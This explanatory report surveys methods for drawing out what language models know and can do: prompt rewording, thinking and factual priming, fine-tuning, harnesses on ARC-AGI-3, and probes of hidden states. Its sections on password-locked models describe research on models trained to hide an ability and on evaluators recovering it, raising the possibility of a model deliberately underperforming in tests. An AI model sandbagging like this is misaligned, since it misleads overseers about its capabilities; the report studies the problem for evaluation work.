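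Their templates changed the instructions and the answer format, whereas Faghih and colleagues, like Thakur and colleagues, reworded the questions themselves. Faghih and colleagues found that whether the median model answered correctly depended on the wording for 37% of MMLU questions and for 20–24% of questions in two mathematics benchmarks and one tool-use benchmark.

Thakur and colleagues report an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between the share of problems a model solves under at least one wording and the share it solves under all of them. This measure is harsh. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 wordings correctly, it would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original wording of some school mathematics problems and 38.2% when it had to answer every wording correctly. Thakur and colleagues also haven't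 compared their automatic grader with human judgement, which matters given what Hua and colleagues found about grading.

Most of these models are small, and the evidence on stronger ones is mixed. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% under three styles of prompt on 1,037 questions. Claude Opus 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied almost as little. But a prompt can do little to help a model that is already right 98% of the time, and the study changed the instructions, not the questions. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%.

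The newest models' scores still vary a lot with the wording of the prompt on at least one open-ended task. *AlienBench* (2026) has models invent alien creatures and scores how novel they are. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each average covers only ten responses, so some of this variation is noise. The task also measures novelty, which has little to do with stored facts.

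For obscure facts, rewording seems to recover little. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that wording affected whether the median model answered correctly on only 6% of questions, because the model failed most questions under every wording. This fits with WikiProfile, where thinking made much more difference than wording.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

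Writing out the steps helps with long division for obvious reasons, but it is less obvious why it should help with "Who is the author of this book?", which has no steps. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigates this using three models whose thinking can be switched on and off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Because the weights are the same in both modes, any difference comes from what happens while the model generates its reply.

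The study used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed wording for each type of question. The selected EntityQuestions items ask for a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse, four relations chosen because the answers are hard to guess. The study sampled up to 100 replies per question and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k replies is correct.

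Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking had only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have closed as k rose, because repeated sampling without thinking would eventually find the same answers. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking gives access to answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable", though they tested only up to 100 samples.

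To compare models they combined the whole curve into one figure, the average relative gain from thinking, with more weight on larger k:

Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ k, for k from 1 to 100

The weaker models had a higher Ω. This may be partly because the formula gives a rise from 10% to 20% five times the weight of a rise from 50% to 60%.

Thinking doesn't seem to help mainly by breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and thinking didn't clearly help more on questions labelled complex, but there were few of those, so the comparison is weak.

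### Filler text and recalled facts

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, before the model answered. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The filler contains no information, but the model computes hidden states for every token, and the answer can draw on them. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come merely from switching the model into its thinking mode.

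On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler fully matched real thinking, but it came fairly close on single tries. With ordinary thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions. By that comparison, filler accounts for at least three quarters of the gain in single-try accuracy.

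The content of the thinking matters too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answers without thinking, it names the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it lists the kings in order and reaches the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from such thinking, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking off. The model then answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

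On both question sets, the recalled facts raised pass@k well above filler of the same length, and recovered most of the gain from thinking even with thinking off. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the facts, it did as well on EntityQuestions as with full thinking, using much less computation. They call this *factual priming*.

Such a list of facts could itself give away the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract the facts and remove those that did. They told it to add nothing, but a hint might still have got through. When they applied a stricter check and removed every fact that mentioned the answer in any way, the remaining facts still helped much more than filler. The hints also came from the tested model's own earlier output, so even a helpful hint is mostly evidence of what that model had stored, much more so than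 if a historian of Nepal had written the list.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can give itself false hints while thinking, and its final answer is then less often right. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the recalled facts with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every recalled fact was correct and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

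Much of this difference may exist because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared replies to the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. This suggests that false facts do some harm, but much less than one would infer from the raw difference. Even these slopes may overstate the harm, because some of the success rates are based on as few as ten replies, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis pulls a fitted slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect. Nobody inserted false facts to test their effect, so they may be a symptom of a reply that was already going wrong.

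Thinking can also make a model less dependable. Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six sizes of Qwen3 and found that average accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3 points, but the share of questions that the models got right under every wording fell by 10.9 points. Across different wordings, 32% of the questions became harder to get right and 25% became easier. On some questions, thinking may therefore help a user who is prepared to try several times but hurt one who needs a reliable first answer.

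Gekhman and colleagues estimate that keeping only the replies in which all the recalled intermediate facts are correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is of limited use, because someone who can check those facts on the web could usually just look up the answer. The researchers suggest that developers could instead reward correct intermediate facts during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve recall when the model has to answer without any written reasoning.

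## Fine-tuning and tools: drawing out an ability or adding one

If no prompt gets the name of Bobby Paterson's band out of a model, an evaluator can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of good answers. The evaluator can also connect it to tools, such as a web browser. Either step may produce the right name, but that doesn't show the model had already stored the fact if it was trained on the answer or had just read the Wikipedia article in its browser.

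METR's (2024) guidelines on elicitation give three reasons for going beyond prompts. If someone steals a model's weights or its developer publishes them, outsiders can fine-tune the model. Even if the weights stay private, the users of a popular model will try prompts and tools that the evaluators never thought of. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in a test while leaving most of the underlying ability in place. All three reasons concern what people could get a model to do, so it hardly matters here whether a small amount of training drew out an ability or added it. The difference does matter to someone who wants to know what the model had learned before that training.

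In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having a capability if it shows that capability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. For translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't. They note that this definition leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. Extending it to fine-tuning is hard because people can spot a dictionary by reading a prompt, but can't tell what was supplied by reading a few million changed weights.

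### Abilities locked behind a password

With an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand whether the ability is there. To be sure it was there, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password.

For programming, mathematics and criticising faulty code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice test MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer gives the model less to learn from than a worked solution and is easier to memorise. Prompting helped only when the prompt contained something very close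 to the password, and solved examples didn't help at all.

The demonstrations usually didn't have to cover the whole test, since training on one category of mathematics problem restored performance on the others. Weaker demonstrations restored less of the ability, though. When another model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it could with the password. Anthropic had used a similar method, with demonstrations from an earlier Claude, when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that this weakens the conclusions of those tests.

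Without good demonstrations, reinforcement learning can still reward the model for good answers if someone can recognise them. This often worked on locked models, but only if they already succeeded occasionally. A model that imitated a very weak mathematician produced few correct solutions to reward.

Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the models on purpose, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. In a small experiment with simple functions, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the ability as models that learned it afterwards. Fine-tuning a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. Those answers can't have taught it much, so perhaps almost any further training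 weakens this kind of lock.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared more techniques on password-locked models and on a second kind they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds, but steering, which changes a model's hidden states while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder kind. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access it requires. Prompting did better here than it had for Greenblatt and colleagues, so its success seems to depend on how the researchers built the lock. Neither result is a good guide to how well prompting would draw out an ability that nobody had hidden. If a model deliberately underperformed during a test, its failures under ordinary prompting would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

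### The argument from small training

In a password-locked model, the ability is there by design. For other models, researchers often argue that a few examples can't contain much information, so if training on them produces a large improvement, most of what the model needed must have been there already.

Greenblatt and colleagues' MMLU set has 15,439 questions with four options each. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so the full answer key is about 31,000 bits. If a model trained on 300 of the questions then does well on thousands of others, it can't have got those answers from the training answers, which contain at most 600 bits.

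But some tasks have very short solutions. A person who learns a safe's six-digit combination, which is only about 20 bits, goes from almost never opening the safe to opening it every time. That improvement doesn't show that they knew the combination all along. A single fact is just as short. Picking out Paterson's band from 1,000 candidates takes about ten bits, which one training example can easily supply.

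So the argument doesn't work for a fact that appears in the training examples, but it works much better for other facts. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on questions about 500 other bassists, and the model then names Love and Money as Paterson's band. Unrelated facts have no short solution, because knowing who played with whom in 500 bands is almost no help in working out who played in the next one.

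Even then, a model may be able to use a shortcut on the test. If the longest option is usually right, a model can learn this from a handful of examples and score well on new questions about subjects it knows nothing about. The word-counting classifier in Zhong and colleagues' study of BERT succeeded similarly. A good control is to give the same training to a model that is unlikely to have the ability and see whether it improves as much.

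*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved little or got worse. If the solutions contained a trick that any model could copy, the smaller versions should have improved too. But larger models may learn new things from fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that the 32-billion version could already reason this well.

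### Counting parameters and bits

There are two main ways to measure how much the training added. The first is to limit how many of the model's parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap, and closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

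If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold only 200 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. That may be enough if the pretrained model's main problem is that it continues questions instead of answering them, as the early GPT model did when asked about the moon landing. Learning to answer could greatly raise its score on an arithmetic test without making it any better at arithmetic. This would still count as elicitation, but not all of the gain should be read as hidden arithmetic ability.

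The second way is to count the information that the model takes from the examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure for this. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer, in bits:

ℓ = −log₂ P(correct answer | question)

An answer with a probability of 1/4 costs two bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 costs one. They add up these costs over all n examples. Then they subtract what n new questions would cost the fully trained model, where L is its average cost per question on a separate test set:

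EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Excess description length (EDL) is roughly the information that a model takes from its training examples and can use on new questions. If the training labels are random, the model learns nothing it can use on new questions, so the expected EDL is zero however long the training lasts.

In a hypothetical example, two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of two bits per question, and finish with a loss of half a bit. The first improves abruptly after four questions, so its total loss is 4 × 2 + 96 × 0.5 = 56 bits. Subtracting its final loss over all 100 questions, 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits, gives an EDL of 6 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so its average loss is about 1.25 bits per question and its EDL is about 75 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed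 more than twelve times as much information.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied this measure to real models and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from one example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In the paper's controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge, which is better evidence than a correlation across tasks.

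EDL doesn't solve the problem of short solutions, though. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner with many possible rules to choose from that sees one example eliminating all but one. They treat this as a model of elicitation, in which the learner already has the ability and the example only shows which rule to use. By this standard, telling someone the combination to a safe would also count as elicitation, because they could already dial any of the million combinations and only needed to know which one to use. A low EDL with a large gain shows that little information was missing, but that information may still have been important.

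How much a model learns from examples also depends on who picked them. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single yes-or-no answer can rule out far more than half of the possible rules. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", a "yes" provides ten bits. With a randomly chosen rule, this would happen once in 1,024 tries, and on average a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. But someone who knows the rule can choose a question whose answer is "yes". People who write demonstrations for fine-tuning often know how to do the task, so a model could learn more from a few of their examples than from the same number of random ones.

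EDL can also mislead because it is an average over the test questions. Training that adds a new ability needed for only 1% of them has a low EDL, even if that 1% is what the evaluator cares about. EDL also depends on the training method, since a different learning rate can change how quickly the loss falls, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same.

The amount of training a behaviour needs can also reflect a model's habits more than its abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B through an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They already knew that the model tended to express distress, and training 5% of those weights made it do so about as much as training all of them did. They had to train at least 25% to make it answer English questions in modern Greek or mention birds in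 almost every sentence. Gemma 3 can almost certainly write Greek when asked, so answering in Greek probably took more weights because it is further from the model's default behaviour, not because the model had to learn the language.

### Memorised facts that fine-tuning could not reach

If a model can state a fact after a little training, that can be evidence that the fact was already stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that failure after a lot of training doesn't show that the fact is missing, at least in small models with artificial training data.

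They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, so the models had no other source for the facts. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the text of a biography up to a fact, they predicted the first token of that fact with over 99% accuracy.

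Next, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. At six questions per person, the training set had 300,000 questions and answers. The models learned to answer nearly all of these, but accuracy on the other half was close to zero for most kinds of fact. The exception was the date of birth, which came directly after the name in every biography and reached 33%. Larger models, longer pretraining and other fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

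More varied text in pretraining did solve the problem. When pretraining included five biographies of each person, with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. With five wordings in the same sentence order, accuracy was only 41%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, small classifiers that predict each fact from the model's hidden states as it processes a biography. With one biography per person, the probe's accuracy in identifying the employer was only about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details (birthday, university, subject) and not to the person, and a question that gives only the name doesn't include those details. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer almost every time as soon as the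 model had processed the person's name.

In this case a simple prompt should do better than fine-tuning. Someone can type the name and the first words of the biography, let the model recite the rest, and find the employer in the fifth sentence. By this report's definition, the facts were encoded all along. Fine-tuning is usually a stronger method than prompting, but a weaker method may still work when fine-tuning fails.

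Large commercial models are unlikely to be this bad, because their training text describes many facts in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one, so text about celebrities may help a model answer questions about obscure people. When they mixed questions about some people into pretraining, with one biography per person, accuracy on the other people rose to 86.6%. Still, models are most likely to fail to recall facts that appear in only one document, in one wording, and Calderon and colleagues found that current models have more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones.

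### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Evaluators can also change the software around the model without changing its weights. This software, often called a harness or scaffold, controls what input the model gets at each step, what information carries over to later steps and which tools the model can use.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

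| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

*Scores in per cent on the semi-private set of games.*

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction to condense the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

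OpenAI had already argued in July that these two features matter. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that enabling them raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also show a large effect.

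In the bottom row of the table, Astra's score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, then keeping the reasoning can't explain the rise, and the cause must be compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Standard score is the right one for judging whether Astra is better than a rival, and the Provider Adapter score is the right one for judging what Astra can do in practice. Mixing them exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the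 Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

The second harness seems mostly to have drawn out an ability the model already had, since it gives no hints about the games, only better access to the model's own earlier work. But the weights alone can't store what happened 300 moves ago, so the 99.9% result depends on both the model and its memory.

It is less clear whether an ability was drawn out or added when the model gets tools that do part of the work. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes and later added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. Astra had the ability to write these programs, but the computer carried out the searches. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly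 with those of its human testers, who had no such help.

### What evaluators should report

METR's guidelines are based on the idea that a failed task should count against a model only if the failure is hard to fix. They divide failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Evaluators should correct these wherever they appear. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test. "Tradeoffs" are failures with a fix that would help on one kind of task but might do harm on another, and evaluators can treat them as either spurious or real.

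METR applies a similar division to missing knowledge. It counts a failure as spurious if the model lacks information that evaluators can put in every prompt, such as today's date or how its tools work, and as real if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires. This resembles Greenblatt and colleagues' rule about the dictionary, because help is acceptable as long as it doesn't supply what the test measures. For the same reason, METR says evaluators shouldn't train a model on solutions to the test tasks.

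METR recommended in 2024 that the final report explain why the model failed in each test run that fell short of the best score, and list any warning signs. For example, a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests that the evaluators tuned the model too closely to the practice tasks. Evaluators should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team would then test this by trying to get a much better score. METR called these recommendations informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

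*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist for researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks them to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, decide what type of analysis they will use and keep test data out of training. It also asks them to report results in a consistent format and include the techniques that didn't work. Including failed techniques is especially useful when someone claims that a model lacks an ability, because readers can see the range of techniques the researchers tried.

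## What internal states show that answers do not

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find the point in a biography at which a model had identified someone's employer. Researchers can also use probes to look for a fact that never appears in a model's answers. Suppose a model keeps giving the wrong answer when asked which band Bobby Paterson was in. A researcher with the model's weights can give it the question followed by the correct answer, "Love and Money", save the hidden state at the end of the answer, and use a small classifier to estimate from that state whether the answer is correct.

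Building such a classifier usually takes three steps, as *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) describes. The researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, without changing its weights, and saves the hidden states from one or more layers. They train the classifier to predict some property of the inputs from those hidden states alone. Then they test it on inputs that weren't in the training set. Many probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight and add up the results:

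P(correct) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B), training determines the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe this simple can't do much computation itself, so if it works, the hidden state probably contains the information in a fairly accessible form. The probe can still pick up patterns from its training examples, as OptiPrompt did with BERT, so the test questions need to be about facts that those examples don't cover.

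### Knowing as ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than their outputs reveal. They needed a measure that works for both probes and probabilities. For each question, they list correct answers and plausible wrong ones, score every candidate, and count how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

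K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. K depends on the scoring method, so one model can have several values for the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when some *internal* method, which can use hidden states, gets a higher average K over a set of facts than every *external* method, which can use only token probabilities. The difference must be statistically significant.

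The researchers tried three external methods. The first is the probability of the answer given the question. The second adjusts that probability for length, since each extra token lowers it. The third, called P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and takes the probability of the reply that means "correct".

The paper's worked example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma 2 9B. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

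| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
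| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie counts as a miss. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

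The example illustrates the definition well, but it is weak evidence that Gemma knows who makes the bus. All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so using 0.5 as the cutoff for accepting an answer would reject both correct ones. "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group", 0.080 to 0.065. A random ordering of the six candidates would put the two correct ones on top once in 15 tries. A rule that ranks answers higher just for sharing a word with the question would also get a K of 1.

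### Right answers that never came up

The full experiment is much stronger evidence. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering the same four relations as the later study of thinking (manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses). For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and had another language model grade them. For 64% of the questions, the dataset's answer didn't come up, so they added it to the candidates.

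The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question was paired with that correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. Including questions the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knows the answer at all, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Using invented wrong answers instead of sampled ones might have taught it only to recognise improbable answers, because the model would assign most invented answers a low probability.

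In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher average K than the best external method. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5), but it was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. P(True) was the best external method every time, and Llama's gap was small because P(True) did especially well with it. Anyone who could show Llama a candidate answer and read the probability of its verdict could therefore have found much of what the probe found.

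For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Most surprisingly, for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong candidate even though the models never produced that answer in the samples.

Luck can't explain many of these cases if each question had many wrong candidates. The paper's grading counts for the spouse questions imply roughly 200 wrong candidates per question, so a probe that scored at random would rank the right spouse first about once in 200 tries. The probe also can't have been relying on the model's probability for each answer, since an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a very low probability. But some of these answers may not be hidden by the paper's definition, because P(True) might also have ranked them first.

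The probe doesn't help a user much unless the right answer is among the candidates. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over the three models. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the correct answer. Someone with a directory of Scottish bands could have the probe score each one as Bobby Paterson's band, though a longer list would also contain more wrong answers that might score higher than the right one.

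### Whether a better question would do as well

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every external method, but Gekhman and colleagues could compare it with only three. They used one wording per question and told the models to return only the answer, which gave them no chance to think. They also didn't optimise their prompts, and accept that a carefully written one might do significantly better. Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may be encoded facts that the right prompt could bring out.

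The probe also had an advantage in the comparison, because it learned from 2,000 questions with graded answers and the external methods learned from none. A fairer test would let the external methods use the same data, for example to choose the best of several hundred prompts for P(True). If the gap remained, poor prompting would be a much less plausible explanation for it.

The strongest challenge to claims of hidden knowledge comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), in which models had to say whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions. Half of them were invalid, so it scored 50%.

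A linear probe, tested on kinds of proof that it hadn't seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's answers didn't distinguish the two, because it always gave YES a higher probability than NO. But the margin was usually wider when the conclusion was valid, so these probabilities gave an AUC of 0.887 without a probe. Changing only the cut-off between YES and NO raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

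| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC from YES/NO probabilities | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC from the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

*Three sizes of Qwen3. The 8B model's written answers score lower partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.*

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. But their correction to the cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates. The relevant comparison is the probe's advantage in AUC, which shrinks from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest.

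Larger models' probabilities may reflect more of what the models compute. But the logic problems had also become easy for them, and a probe can't improve much on an AUC of 0.98. Villuri and colleagues' maze problems, where a model has to check the final position of an ant after a series of moves, suggest that difficulty affects how much a probe adds. With two or three moves, the 0.6B model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe reached 0.704, a wider gap than on any of the logic problems. With four to six moves, both were close to chance. The probe was most useful when the model had partly worked out the answer, and an obscure fact that a model half remembers seems closer to that case than to a logic problem it nearly always gets right.

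It is unclear how large the gap would be for factual questions in a much bigger model. Gekhman and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because of the compute required, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of their experiment with larger models.

### Economic statistics from hidden states

A larger model provides evidence on a different kind of question. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested whether hidden states could supply economic statistics about places and companies. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number the model wrote and trained a linear model to predict the true figure from the hidden state at the last word of the prompt. So that the linear model couldn't succeed by learning what is typical of each US state, they tested it only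 on counties in states it hadn't seen in training.

For common statistics such as population and unemployment, the written answers were at least as accurate as the linear model's estimates. The linear model did far better on rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. When language models wrote answers for these rarer statistics, they tended to repeat a few round values, so many counties got the same figure, while the linear model's estimates varied from county to county. Fifty training examples were enough for the linear model to beat the written answers on nearly every statistic.

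Buckmann and colleagues scored both methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put all the counties in the right order and about 0 when they're no better than random. With Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, the linear model's average score was about 0.16 higher than that of the written answers. The 70B result may understate the advantage, because the hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy of the model and the written answers from the full version. Reasoning before answering didn't close the gap. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the model it was based on, but its estimates weren't consistently better than that model's.

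Llama probably hadn't stored most of the mortgage figures. The hidden state for a county could reflect how rich, rural or coastal the county is, and the linear model could learn from 50 labelled examples how those features relate to overdue mortgages. Results for US companies support this explanation. On most variables, a hidden state produced by the company's name alone, with no mention of any statistic, worked as well as one produced by the full sentence. Buckmann and colleagues attribute the estimates to the model's general knowledge of places and companies. An observer can still use that knowledge, but it differs from the stored facts that *Inside-Out* set out to measure.

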